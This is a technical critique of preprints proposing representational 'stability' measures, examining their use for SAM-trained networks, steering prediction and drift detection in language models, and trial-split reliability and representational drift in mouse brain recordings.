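The CKA figures are much harder to interpret. The first row's value is 1.000 only because it compares the baseline with itself. Every other row compares two training runs, which would differ even with the same recipe. Isolating SAM's effect on the geometry requires the CKA between two ordinary SGD runs with different seeds, which Raju doesn't report. Ding and colleagues used this kind of comparison as the baseline in their tests on BERT.

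The gap is serious on CIFAR-100. CKA drops to 0.772 at the smallest radius, where S matches the baseline's to three decimal places and accuracy is only 0.15 points higher. CKA then stays between 0.765 and 0.777 while the radius grows twentyfold. If SAM were pushing the representation away from the baseline, a larger radius should push it farther. We would see this same drop and plateau if any two runs on CIFAR-100 had a CKA of about 0.77, with or without SAM. Starting both runs from the same initial weights wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since small differences early in training tend to grow.

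CIFAR-10 gives better evidence of a real effect. Most of the drop in CKA again comes at the first step, from 1.000 to 0.949, and that part may be ordinary variation between runs. But CKA then keeps falling at every radius, to 0.925, and its standard deviation over seeds is at most 0.003. So SAM probably accounts for at least the last 0.024.

The missing comparison, of SGD networks with each other, would need no further training, because the 15 SGD networks on each collection already form 105 pairs. If the average CKA of these pairs on CIFAR-100 were 0.95, the drop to 0.772 would be a large effect of SAM after all.

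An earlier version of the preprint described the experiment as controlled evidence that S is "orthogonal to both accuracy and similarity". The current version says only that accuracy changes modestly while CKA and S respond differently. The weaker claim about accuracy is justified, because accuracy did change, by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.09 on CIFAR-100, and S moved with it. On CIFAR-100 both are highest at the largest radius, and on CIFAR-10 both rise and then dip at r = 0.20. Over the six settings, the rank correlation between average accuracy and average S is 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Six settings of one parameter can't establish a general link, but they don't show that S and accuracy are unrelated either.

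Raju gives better evidence that S differs from a measure that uses the class labels. Raju also calculated the share of the total variance that lies between classes, which is high when images of the same class cluster tightly. As r went from 0 to 0.05, SAM loosened the classes on both datasets, but S rose noticeably only on CIFAR-10. The share fell from 0.562 to 0.520 on CIFAR-100, where S rose by 0.001, and from 0.849 to 0.796 on CIFAR-10, where S rose by 0.066.

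The reason S rose on CIFAR-10 is unknown. SAM may have spread the geometry more evenly over the 512 units, or it may have changed the units' average activity, which can also change S. Recalculating S after centring every feature would help to distinguish between these explanations.

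## Tests of steering and drift detection in language models

Raju has proposed two uses for stability scores in language models. The first is to predict, before deployment, whether a model can be steered, meaning that its output can be changed by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. The second is to detect drift, a change in the model's geometry, after deployment and before performance suffers. The January version of *Geometric Stability* included experiments on both uses. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), an April preprint, presents them separately, and the current version of *Geometric Stability* makes no claim about either use.

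### The steering experiments

The steering experiments used sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single list of numbers and don't write text. They covered three tasks. In the first, 69 models processed 1,000 artificial sentences that followed the pattern of "overall, the feature was superb", half of them positive and half negative. In the second, 35 models processed 800 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the third, 35 models processed pairs of sentences from MNLI, where the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

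The procedure for each model was as follows:

1. Divide the sentences into two equal sets, A and B.
2. Calculate S and the other candidate predictors on set A.
3. Train a linear probe on half of set B, and scale its weight vector to a length of 1. Call the result ŵ.
4. Add αŵ to the embeddings of the other half of set B, for nine values of α from −2 to 2, and record the largest drop in the probe's accuracy.

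Raju repeated this with 15 random seeds, averaged the results for each model, and calculated the rank correlation between each predictor and the drop in accuracy:

| Predictor | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based Shesha | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Silhouette score | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.650 |
| Procrustes match to the labels | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
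| Feature-split stability (S) | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |

The Fisher discriminant, a much older measure, divides the variance between classes by the variance within them. The silhouette score compares each point's distance from its own class with its distance from the nearest other class. The Procrustes match measures how closely the embeddings can be rotated onto an ideal arrangement with one point per class.

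S is the only measure in the table that doesn't use the labels, and it predicted little on real sentences. With 35 models, the 95% interval around 0.103 runs from about −0.24 to 0.42, so a modest relationship is still possible. The MNLI figure is less certain because the April paper gives 0.221 in its table but 0.35 in its text, where it calls the result not significant. Raju gave 0.354 in January with a p-value of 0.037, which is significant by the usual standard.

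Raju attributes the higher correlation on the artificial sentences to their simplicity. They vary in little besides sentiment, so a geometry that is consistent overall is also likely to be consistent for sentiment. Sets A and B are also less separate for these sentences, because the template can produce only 512 different ones. At least 488 of the 1,000 are therefore repeats, and many sentences almost certainly occur in both sets. The two real datasets don't have this problem.

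### Task alignment under the name of stability

Label-based Shesha is

ρ(D(X), D(y)),

where D(X) is the list of distances between the embeddings and D(y) is a list with 0 for each pair of inputs that share a label and 1 for each pair that don't. The score is high when inputs with the same label lie closer together than inputs with different labels.

For the four photographs of the cat and the truck, the label-based score is 0.87 if the labels are "cat" and "truck", and 0 if they are "day" and "night", although a probe could learn either distinction perfectly. Both values stay the same across all four rotated versions of the table, while S ranges from −1/2 to 1. The label-based score therefore measures task alignment and does not measure the property that distinguishes S from similarity.

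The formula does not split, resample or disturb the representation. The paper defines three other label-based variants, and two of these also measure how well the classes separate. One is the share of variance between classes, and the other is the average distance between members of different classes divided by the average distance within classes. Only the third variant involves stability in the ordinary sense. It finds the direction that best separates two classes, finds it again in random subsamples, and averages the absolute cosine between the results. Raju reports no steering results for this variant, so the experiments don't show whether a stable class direction makes a model easier to steer.

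Raju argues that the label-based Shesha score measures more than class separation. After he controlled for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, it still had partial correlations of 0.665, 0.764 and 0.620 with the drop in accuracy on the three tasks. He attributes the remaining correlation to the reliability of class structure under perturbation. A simpler explanation is that these are all imperfect measures of separation, and each reflects aspects of it that the others don't. The Procrustes match also kept partial correlations of 0.522 on SST-2 and 0.491 on MNLI, and its raw correlation on SST-2 was the highest in the table. Raju's tables class it as a stability measure, but like label-based Shesha, it only compares the embeddings with an arrangement built from the labels.

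Raju also shuffled the labels, and the average label-based score fell to −0.001 on every task, from 0.60 for the artificial sentences, 0.23 for SST-2 and 0.02 for MNLI. The score therefore depends on the labels, as it should. On MNLI, the distances hardly reflected the labels in any of the models, so the correlation of 0.974 comes from ranking the models by very small differences.

### What counted as steering

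A two-class probe classifies a sentence as positive when w·e + b is greater than zero, where e is the embedding, w the weight vector and b a constant. Adding αŵ to every embedding, where ŵ is the unit vector along w, raises this sum by α times the length of w. This has the same effect as leaving the embeddings unchanged and moving the probe's boundary by a distance α.

A large enough push moves every sentence to the same side of the probe's boundary, so the probe gives them all the same answer and its accuracy on balanced data drops to 50%. A probe that starts at 90% can therefore lose about 40 points, while one that starts at 65% can lose only about 15. If the embeddings have a length of 1, a push of 2 is large enough for any boundary that passes between them. The "steering effect" would then be little more than the probe's original accuracy minus 50 points, and any good measure of class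 separation would predict it.

The paper doesn't give the length of the embeddings in these experiments. If they are much longer than 1, the same push moves fewer sentences across the boundary, and the result depends partly on the scale of a model's embeddings. Whatever their length, comparing the predictors with the probe's original accuracy would help. Raju says that stability identifies models that classify well and steer badly, but none of his tables controls for accuracy.

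In a comparison with 20 random directions, the probe's direction lowered accuracy 10.8 times as much on the artificial sentences, 2.7 times as much on SST-2, and 1.3 times as much on MNLI. Part of the drop in any direction is due to chance, because the procedure records the worst of nine results. One of the nine is the unsteered accuracy, so the recorded drop can never be negative. On MNLI, a random direction would have produced most of the recorded drop too.

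Raju acknowledges testing finished sentence embeddings, not the internal activity of a model while it writes. Steering a chatbot is meant to change the text it produces, which is a harder test than making a probe fail.

### Other predictors of steering

Independent studies of models that do generate text also find that class separation predicts steering. A common method collects a model's activity for examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, and takes the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. Researchers can project all the examples onto this direction and calculate the discriminability index,

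d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where the μ are the averages of the two groups and the σ² are their variances. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked less well on datasets where the two groups overlapped.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on three models with about eight or nine billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour and model. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97%.

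The medians do not show some failures. Steering at the chosen layers lowered Llama's sycophancy score from 0.86 to 0.82, whereas steering at the best layer would have raised it to 0.88. Steering at the top three layers raised Gemma's hallucination score from 0.32 to 0.76, well short of the best layer's 0.96.

Choosing layers by d′ also worked when the models wrote free text. The top three layers achieved a median of 90% to 100% of the best improvement, depending on which tokens the researchers used to build the steering direction. Predicting success on individual examples was less reliable. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues), an earlier account of the work limited to Gemma and multiple-choice questions, reported that an example's position along the steering direction predicted success when d′ was high. The later paper found that this did not hold consistently for free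 text.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took a different approach to prediction, applying a model's own output layer to its intermediate activity to measure how easily a concept could be read there. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, the highest score at any layer correlated with steering effectiveness at 0.86 to 0.91.

These studies compare datasets, layers or concepts within a model, whereas Raju compares models on the same task, so they don't replicate his experiment. They make it more plausible that a representation organised around a concept is easier to steer along that concept, but this evidence doesn't depend on a measure of stability. The square of d′ is twice Fisher's ratio for two groups along a line, so the closest independent support is for Fisher's ratio, the older measure in Raju's table.

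### Drift between base and instruction-tuned models

In the first drift experiment, Raju compared 23 pairs of language models from 11 families, with between 0.14 and 7 billion parameters. In nearly every pair, one was a base model trained to predict text and the other was a version further trained to follow instructions. Each model received four sets of 50 prompts. Raju averaged the last layer's activity over the tokens of each prompt, scaled the result to a length of 1 and calculated

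drift = 1 − ρ(D(X), D(Y)),

where X comes from the base model and Y from the tuned one. The average was 25.1%, against 12.9% for one minus CKA (12.8% in the January version). The difference was greatest for the Llama models, at 34.0% against 6.5%, and smallest for BLOOM, where the measures nearly agreed.

The formula correlates the RDMs of two models, as RSA does, so it measures similarity. It does not split the features into halves, and it cannot give a drift score for a single representation. The paper's appendix gives the same formula for the experiments with noise and other alterations, so none of the drift results tests feature-split stability.

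The Shesha software distinguishes stability from similarity. Its guide to the drift functions, *Drift Metrics*, defines drift as one minus RDM similarity, and the guide's example for monitoring training calculates S separately. The source code uses complete RDMs for drift, and version 0.2.0 placed RDM comparison in the same module as CKA and Procrustes.

Raju explains the larger drift figure by saying that CKA ignores rotation while Shesha is sensitive to it. S is sensitive to rotation, but he measured drift between complete cosine RDMs, which rotation doesn't change. The drift between any two of the four cat and truck tables is therefore exactly zero. He also says that CKA gives most weight to the strongest components, which could account for part of the difference.

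Centring could explain another part, because adding a constant to a feature can change cosine distances but not CKA. Adding 10 to feature 2 for every photograph in the original cat and truck table changes the order of the cosine distances. Their rank correlation with the original distances is 0.74, a drift of 26%, while CKA remains 1. Scaling the rows to a length of 1 first, as Raju did, lowers CKA only to 0.98.

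Instruction-tuned models may well have such a constant in this experiment, because Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one. A chat template surrounds the prompt with markers and sometimes adds a standard opening message. Base models often have no template, so the two models in a pair could have received different text, and the averages over tokens would include the additions. Rerunning the experiment with bare prompts and centred features would separate this effect from a change in how the model represents the prompts.

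One of the 23 pairs consists of two Pythia base models, neither of them instruction-tuned. One was trained on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Their drift was 10.6%, lower than in 21 of the other 22 pairs. More pairs like this would provide a baseline for how much geometry differs between models without instruction tuning.

### Why 25% is not twice as much as 13%

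Each drift percentage is one minus a similarity score, so a drift of 25% does not mean that a quarter of the geometry has changed. Different scores respond differently to the same change. The range of possible drift values also differs, since one minus a rank correlation can reach 2.

CKA and correlation are both cosines, so we could report the corresponding angles instead. The average scores of 0.749 for the RDMs and 0.871 for CKA become 41.5 and 29.4 degrees. The ratio between the two measures of change falls from 1.96 to 1.41, although the data and each measure's ranking of the models stay the same. The claim that Shesha detects "2× greater geometric change" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

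The same objection applies to a shared alarm threshold. Raju added random noise to the weights of 26 sentence-embedding models in 51 steps, and compared the noise levels at which each measure passed 5%. At a noise level of 0.10, the noise added to each set of weights is a tenth as spread out as the weights themselves. Some of the average results were:

| Noise level | Accuracy lost (points) | RDM drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
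|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.30 | 9.4 | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 |

RDM drift passed 5% before CKA drift did in 19 of the 26 models, and at the same step in the other seven. On average, RDM drift passed 5% at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA drift at 0.136. Raju calls this an earlier warning, but lowering the CKA threshold would make its alarm just as early. On the average curves, CKA drift is about 3.6% when RDM drift reaches 5%.

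Procrustes distance reached the 5% warning threshold first in all 26 models, at an average noise level of 0.040. When the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, Procrustes drift also doubles, while the other two measures grow more than fourfold. Procrustes drift behaves like an ordinary distance and the others like squared distances, which are always smaller for small changes. Squaring the Procrustes values keeps the same information and the same ordering of the alterations, but the values then reach 5% only at a noise level of about 0.145, later than either of the other measures.

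RDM drift also gave no earlier warning than CKA in text-generating language models, the kind most people would want to monitor. In Raju's January version, the same test on 15 of these models gave average thresholds of 0.117 for CKA and 0.120 for RDM drift, so CKA was slightly earlier. The April paper reports other results for these models but omits the thresholds.

All three measures predicted the loss of accuracy about equally well. Their rank correlations with it were 0.927 for RDM drift, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes on the embedding models, and 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903 on the language models. These correlations are high partly because more noise both increases drift and lowers accuracy, so the noise level alone would probably predict the loss well too. The correlations dropped to about 0.67 when Raju altered the language models with LoRA.

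### False alarms

LoRA is an efficient way to fine-tune a model by adding small matrices to its weights. Raju filled these matrices with random numbers instead of training them, so the test covers controlled damage to a model, not the effects of real fine-tuning. He varied the size and scale of the matrices and counted a false alarm whenever drift passed 5% but accuracy on SST-2 fell by less than one point.

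The April paper reports two different sets of false alarm rates for stable cases. The text gives 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for RDM drift and CKA, while a figure gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for RDM drift, out of 124 cases. Both sets would fit 48 false alarms for Procrustes and 8 for RDM drift, a ratio of six to one, if the text's percentages are out of 109 cases. The difference of 15 cases equals the number of models, so the larger count may include an extra setting for each model that set off neither alarm.

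That ratio results from the shared threshold. Raju attributes the false alarms to small changes in the weakest components, which add up in the Procrustes distance. He points out that the mildest alteration gave a Procrustes drift of 1.50%, 37 times the RDM drift of 0.04%. But squaring 1.50% gives about 0.02%, which is less than the RDM drift. An engineer who wanted fewer alarms from Procrustes could raise its threshold.

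RDM drift can also raise false alarms. Storing each of the language models' weights in four bits produced an average RDM drift of 6.2% on the prompts, above the alarm threshold, and a CKA drift of 4.2%, below it. In a separate test on nearly the same models, this compression lowered accuracy on SST-2 by only 0.21 points.

Raju also compares the measures by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful alteration gets a higher drift score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the LoRA alterations, it was 0.990 for RDM drift, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. The sixfold difference in false alarms almost disappears when each measure has its own threshold.

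With thresholds set to allow false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, RDM drift detected 90.2% of the harmful alterations and Procrustes detected 85.4%. The 15 models and 11 LoRA settings make 165 cases. If 124 of these were harmless, RDM drift detected 37 of the 41 harmful ones and Procrustes detected 35.

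## Repeated recordings from brains

Long before Raju split features into halves, neuroscientists were measuring how well a geometry reproduces. They keep all the recorded neurons and split the repeated measurements instead.

### Trial splits and the noise ceiling

Workshop slides from MRC CBU (2014), a brain research unit in Cambridge, compare distance measures by their trial-split reliability, which is the correlation between RDMs from two halves of the trials. The method is still common. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a 2026 brain-scanning study, averages the correlation over 100 random divisions of the scanning runs. Another 2026 study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, compares even with odd repetitions and applies the Spearman–Brown correction.

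Noise that many neurons share, such as a change in alertness, can raise feature-split stability because it affects both halves of the neurons. In a trial split, a trial on which the animal was unusually alert falls into only one half, so it lowers the agreement between the halves.

Researchers also use repeated measurements to judge models of the brain. Suppose a model's RDM has an average correlation of 0.4 with the RDMs of several people. The model may be poor, or the recordings may be so noisy that even a perfect model would score no higher. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines the noise ceiling as the correlation the true model would be expected to reach, given the noise in the data.

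The true model is unknown, so researchers estimate an upper and a lower bound for its score. For the upper bound, they rank the distances in each person's RDM, average the ranks across people, and correlate this average with each person's RDM. No other RDM can have a higher average Spearman correlation with these people's RDMs. But the average contains some of each person's noise, so it scores higher than the true model would. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of the other people's RDMs. That average comes from limited data, so it scores lower than the true model would.

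The bounds can be far apart. Suppose each person's RDM is the true one plus independent noise, and any two people's RDMs correlate at 0.25. The true RDM then correlates with each person's at √0.25, or 0.5, because only one of them contains noise. The bounds would be about 0.35 and 0.66 with four people, and about 0.44 and 0.56 with twelve. A model that scores 0.4 would reach the ceiling in the four-person study but not in the twelve-person one.

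A model's correlation with the data can therefore exceed the split-half correlation, which the aphasia study uses as a ceiling. If two halves correlate at 0.25, the Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of 0.4 for the complete data, and a perfect model could reach a correlation of √0.4, or about 0.63.

The meaning of a noise ceiling also depends on what varies between the recordings being compared. Nili and colleagues compare people, so both noise and real differences between brains lower their ceiling. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* leaves out one session at a time, so changes between sessions lower its ceiling.

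The choice of distance affects reliability too. Walther and colleagues compared several distances on simulations and four sets of brain scans in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016). Continuous distances were much more reliable than the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two stimuli apart, partly because accuracy moves in steps. They recommend a crossvalidated distance, which removes a bias. Noise pushes two measured patterns apart even when the true patterns are identical, so ordinary distances are too large on average. Crossvalidation measures the difference between patterns a and b twice, on separate data, and takes the inner product of the two results:

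(a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂).

The noise in the two differences is independent and cancels on average, so two identical patterns have an expected distance of zero.

The bias can distort a comparison between two halves of the trials when some stimuli have fewer repetitions than others. The average responses to the less-repeated stimuli are noisier, so they lie farther from all the others in both halves. The two RDMs can then agree even if the neurons' responses don't depend on the stimuli.

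### The June version of the mouse study

Raju applied trial splits to recordings that Steinmetz and colleagues published in 2019. Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz (2021) describe the experiment in *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity*. Mice saw stimuli of varying contrast on the left, the right, both sides or neither side of a screen, and earned water by turning a wheel or holding it still. Two or three probes at a time recorded hundreds of neurons in several brain regions. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) reports 29,134 neurons in 42 regions across all sessions.

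In the June version, *Geometric Stability of Neural Population Codes*, Raju ranked the regions by trial-split reliability, from 0.44 in the striatum to 0.19 in the hippocampus. Centroid similarity, which measures how much a region's average activity patterns stay the same over time, gave roughly the reverse order, from 0.94 in the hippocampus to 0.83 in the striatum.

Reliability also correlated with how closely a region's activity followed the animal's behaviour from trial to trial (correlation 0.18, p = 0.005). The correlation was 0.002 for centroid similarity and 0.01 for decoding accuracy. Raju concluded that reliable geometry matters to behaviour in a way that the other two measures do not capture.

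The correlation is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ranks, and is probably less certain than its p-value suggests. The 229 recordings, each covering one region in one session, came from only ten mice. Recordings from the same mouse tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 229 independent recordings would. If the same trials are used to calculate both the reliability score and the measure of behaviour, a noisy stretch can also lower both and produce a correlation between them.

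### Neurons, trials and reliability

The ranking of regions had a more basic problem, because reliability depends on how many neurons and trials the researcher happens to have. A simplified model shows how much. It uses squared distances, averaged over neurons. Let D be the typical true distance between two conditions, V the variance of the true distances from pair to pair in the whole population, v the variance of the noise left in each difference after averaging over trials, and N the number of neurons. If the neurons are independent and their responses follow bell curves, then

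reliability = (V + 2D²/N) / (V + 2D²/N + (4Dv + 2v²)/N).

The term 2D²/N comes from the choice of neurons. It adds to the agreement because both halves contain the same neurons. The term with v comes from trial noise, which differs between the halves. With D = 1, V = 0.1 and v equal to 10 divided by the number of trials in each half, the results are:

| Neurons | 2 trials per half | 10 trials per half |
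|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

All six values describe the same population with the same geometry. Two regions that represent the stimuli equally well could therefore show a gap like the one between 0.44 and 0.19 if one recording had more neurons or trials. The raw correlations also depend on the sample, so such differences could affect the ranking even if, as Raju argued in June, it was visible in those correlations before any choices specific to his method.

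In the revision, Raju drew 10 neurons from every recording, with two repetitions of each condition in each half, and averaged the results over up to 100 draws. Matching the repetitions exactly also removes the bias from unequal trial counts. The mean reliability over 312 recordings was 0.0402. Such a small sample would give a low value for almost any noisy population, so the figure doesn't mean these brain regions lack a reproducible geometry.

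Matching the number of neurons makes recordings comparable but discards most of the neurons in a large recording. The alternative is to correct the similarity score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) presents an estimator of CKA that corrects for limited neurons and limited stimuli together.

### What the revision found

Raju compared the mean reliability of 0.0402 with a benchmark that treats the trials of each condition as interchangeable. He resampled the trials at random with replacement and recalculated reliability, which averaged 0.1095. The observed value is lower, which might suggest that the order of trials matters.

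However, drawing with replacement can put the same trial in both halves, which a real split never does. If the neurons' responses didn't depend on the stimuli, a real split would give a reliability of about zero. In the benchmark, with m trials per condition, the two averages for a condition would correlate at 2/(m + 1), and the distances would correlate at roughly the square of that, which is 0.03 for ten trials and 0.11 for five. The benchmark is therefore probably too high, and the gap is poor evidence of change over time. Raju says the benchmark is not a ceiling and the gap doesn't estimate any particular process in time.

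The averages still showed some of the regional pattern, with reliability of 0.0763 in visual areas, 0.0671 in motor areas and 0.0189 in the hippocampus. A test for any difference among 16 regions, adjusted for firing rate and signal quality, gave p = 0.046. After correction for the number of tests, the q-value was 0.092, which is not significant by the usual standard. A similar test on the size of crossvalidated distances showed no significant difference (p = 0.43).

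The study could easily have missed real differences between regions. Visual areas scored higher than the hippocampus, with p = 0.004 before correction and q = 0.18 after correction. Sixteen regions allow up to 120 such comparisons, and the smallest p-value possible with ten mice in a two-sided exact test is about 0.002. A difference present in every mouse could therefore be non-significant after correction if it were the only such difference. The revision removes the evidence for a ranking but doesn't show that the regions are equally reliable.

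The link to behaviour disappeared more completely. Raju now estimated reliability and the relation to behaviour from separate sets of trials, and accounted for similarity between recordings from the same mouse. Over 310 recordings, the coefficient was −0.0096 (p = 0.90). Reliability also didn't predict how well a classifier could decode the stimulus (p = 0.31). For decoding the direction of the animal's response, the p-value was 0.088, or 0.0498 after adjustment for recording quality, but neither result was significant after correction. Several parts of the analysis changed between versions, so it is unclear which change removed the original correlation with behaviour.

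### Early and late trials

The clearest result in the revision concerns time within a session. Raju split the same early and late trials in two ways. With four trials in order, a blocked split compares trials 1 and 2 with trials 3 and 4, while an interleaved split might compare trials 1 and 3 with trials 2 and 4. If the responses change during the session, the blocked halves will differ more than the interleaved halves.

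Interleaving raised the correlation between RDMs by 0.0267 on average (p = 0.00195). This increase is small in absolute terms but large relative to the mean reliability of 0.0402.

The second test divided the repetitions into four successive blocks and compared the RDMs of every pair. The correlation between RDMs fell by 0.0191 for each additional step between blocks (p = 0.00098). At that rate, the correlation between the first and last blocks, which are three steps apart, would be about 0.038 lower than between neighbouring blocks.

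Raju analysed both effects using each mouse as a unit, and both remained significant after correction. The p-values are 1/1,024 and 2/1,024, the two smallest that an exact one-sided test on ten mice can give. The decline with separation therefore probably appeared in all ten mice, and the advantage of interleaving in at least nine.

It is less clear what changed during the sessions. A uniform rise or fall in activity can't explain the result, because multiplying every neuron's response by the same factor would leave cosine distances unchanged. But a probe could shift slightly in the tissue and record some neurons less well. Mice that work for water also become less thirsty, which could change their attention or movement. Raju's tests don't distinguish these possibilities from a change in how the brain represents the stimuli.

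### Recordings of odour responses

Raju also looked for a circuit that might make geometry more reliable, using recordings from mice smelling odours, published by Bolding and Franks in 2018. Piriform cortex receives its input from the olfactory bulb and has many recurrent connections, which link neurons within the same area. In principle, these connections can complete a familiar pattern from partial input.

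In the June version, reliability was 0.47 in the olfactory bulb, 0.53 in piriform cortex with its recurrent connections blocked, and 0.60 in intact piriform cortex. This order fitted the hypothesis, but neither difference tested was significant (p = 0.35 for bulb against cortex and 0.16 for blocked against intact cortex).

For the revision, Raju matched the number of neurons within pairs of recordings. Cortex scored 0.104 higher than the bulb in five pairs (p = 0.34). Intact cortex scored only 0.003 higher than blocked cortex in three pairs (p = 0.50), so the effect of blocking almost vanished. The files don't identify the animals, and Raju treats both comparisons as descriptive.

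Raju's simulations don't single out recurrence either. When the simulated networks received only a quarter of the usual input, recurrent connections gave a reliability 0.064 higher than a feedforward method of removing noise. Their advantage over divisive normalisation, in which the activity of the whole population scales down each neuron's response, was 0.036 and not significant. Raju also excluded 10 of the 20 networks because recurrent activity failed to settle on a few trials.

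### Drift over days

Changes over days and weeks can be much larger than those within a session. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study in which neurons in the parietal cortex of mice running through a maze gradually changed their preferred locations, even though the mice already performed almost perfectly. Decoders trained on one day's activity did worse on more distant days.

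The amount of drift depends on the brain region, the stimulus and the animal's experience. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that mouse neurons responded consistently to gratings over many weeks, but many of the same neurons responded less stably to a natural film. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found relatively stable responses to odours over months. Earlier work cited in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* found that smelling an odour every day halves the drift of piriform responses to it.

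In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) studied whether a geometry can persist through such changes. They trained six mice to walk around a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic headstage carrying a microscope. Over 47 days and up to 14 sessions per mouse, they imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four areas of cortex. They divided the track into 36 positions and averaged each neuron's activity at each position.

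The activity pattern for a given position changed a great deal. Its average correlation was 0.466 between adjacent sessions and 0.117 between the most distant ones. A fitted exponential curve fell to 37% of its starting value after about 9.5 sessions, or roughly a month. Differences in speed, acceleration and the forces the mice applied explained little of the decline.

Peters and colleagues then correlated the activity patterns for every pair of positions within each session. The resulting 36-by-36 table describes the session's geometry much as an RDM does. Although the activity for each position changed between sessions, the relations between positions hardly changed. The correlation between tables from different sessions averaged 0.957, and it fell only from 0.973 for adjacent sessions to 0.939 for the most distant.

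A rotation would produce this combination, so the researchers tested for one by aligning each pair of sessions with Procrustes analysis. Alignment raised the average correlation between matching positions from 0.334 to 0.979. The remaining mismatch was 0.258 times the size of the target, or about 7% when squared.

The evidence for preserved geometry is strong, but two of the controls make it look more specific than it is. Peters and colleagues compared the correlation of 0.957 with an average of 0.210 after shuffling the position labels. Shuffling separates neighbouring positions, which should have similar activity in any population that represents position smoothly. Two groups of neurons with unrelated preferences could therefore both produce a table in which only nearby positions are similar. Shifting all the labels around the track by the same number of steps would be a harder test because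 it would keep neighbours together.

The Procrustes result is also weaker as independent evidence than it seems. The researchers fitted and scored each rotation on the same 36 averages, with many more neurons than positions. Even shuffled data reached a correlation of 0.497 after alignment. A rotation can't change distances, so the much higher value of 0.979 requires the two geometries to be similar, but the tables had already shown that. Fitting the rotation to some positions and scoring it on others would show whether one rotation describes the code as a whole.

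Drift that rotates a representation can change its feature-split stability and can also make a fixed readout fail. In the original table of the cat and the truck, a classifier could tell cats from trucks by the sign of feature 1, which is positive for cats. The rotation of features 1 and 3 changes the cats' value from 2 to −0.4 and the trucks' from −2 to 0.4, so the same classifier would get all four photographs wrong.

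In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues measured this problem in parietal recordings from mice running a virtual maze. At most 1% of the neurons ranked among the most useful tenth for decoding every day. A single linear decoder fitted to several days at once still worked. It did better than it would have if the drift had been random, but was less accurate than a separate decoder for each day. Allowing the decoder's weights to change by about 12–25% between sessions was enough to match the daily decoders, so the brain might compensate for the drift with fairly modest changes in its connections.

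Other recordings give weaker evidence that geometry is preserved. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, reanalysed responses in mouse visual cortex and compared each session's table of correlations between stimuli with the tables from other sessions. The correlation between two tables was typically about 0.4, and the interval between sessions made almost no difference. If the geometry had changed a little every day, tables from sessions farther apart should have been less correlated.

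Trial-split reliability would help to interpret the 0.4. Noise within each session lowers the correlation between sessions, and the standard correction is

r₁₂ / √(r₁r₂),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two sessions' tables and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of each table. If both reliabilities were 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 1 and noise could explain the whole disagreement. If they were 0.9, it would be 0.44, and the geometry itself would have changed substantially between sessions.
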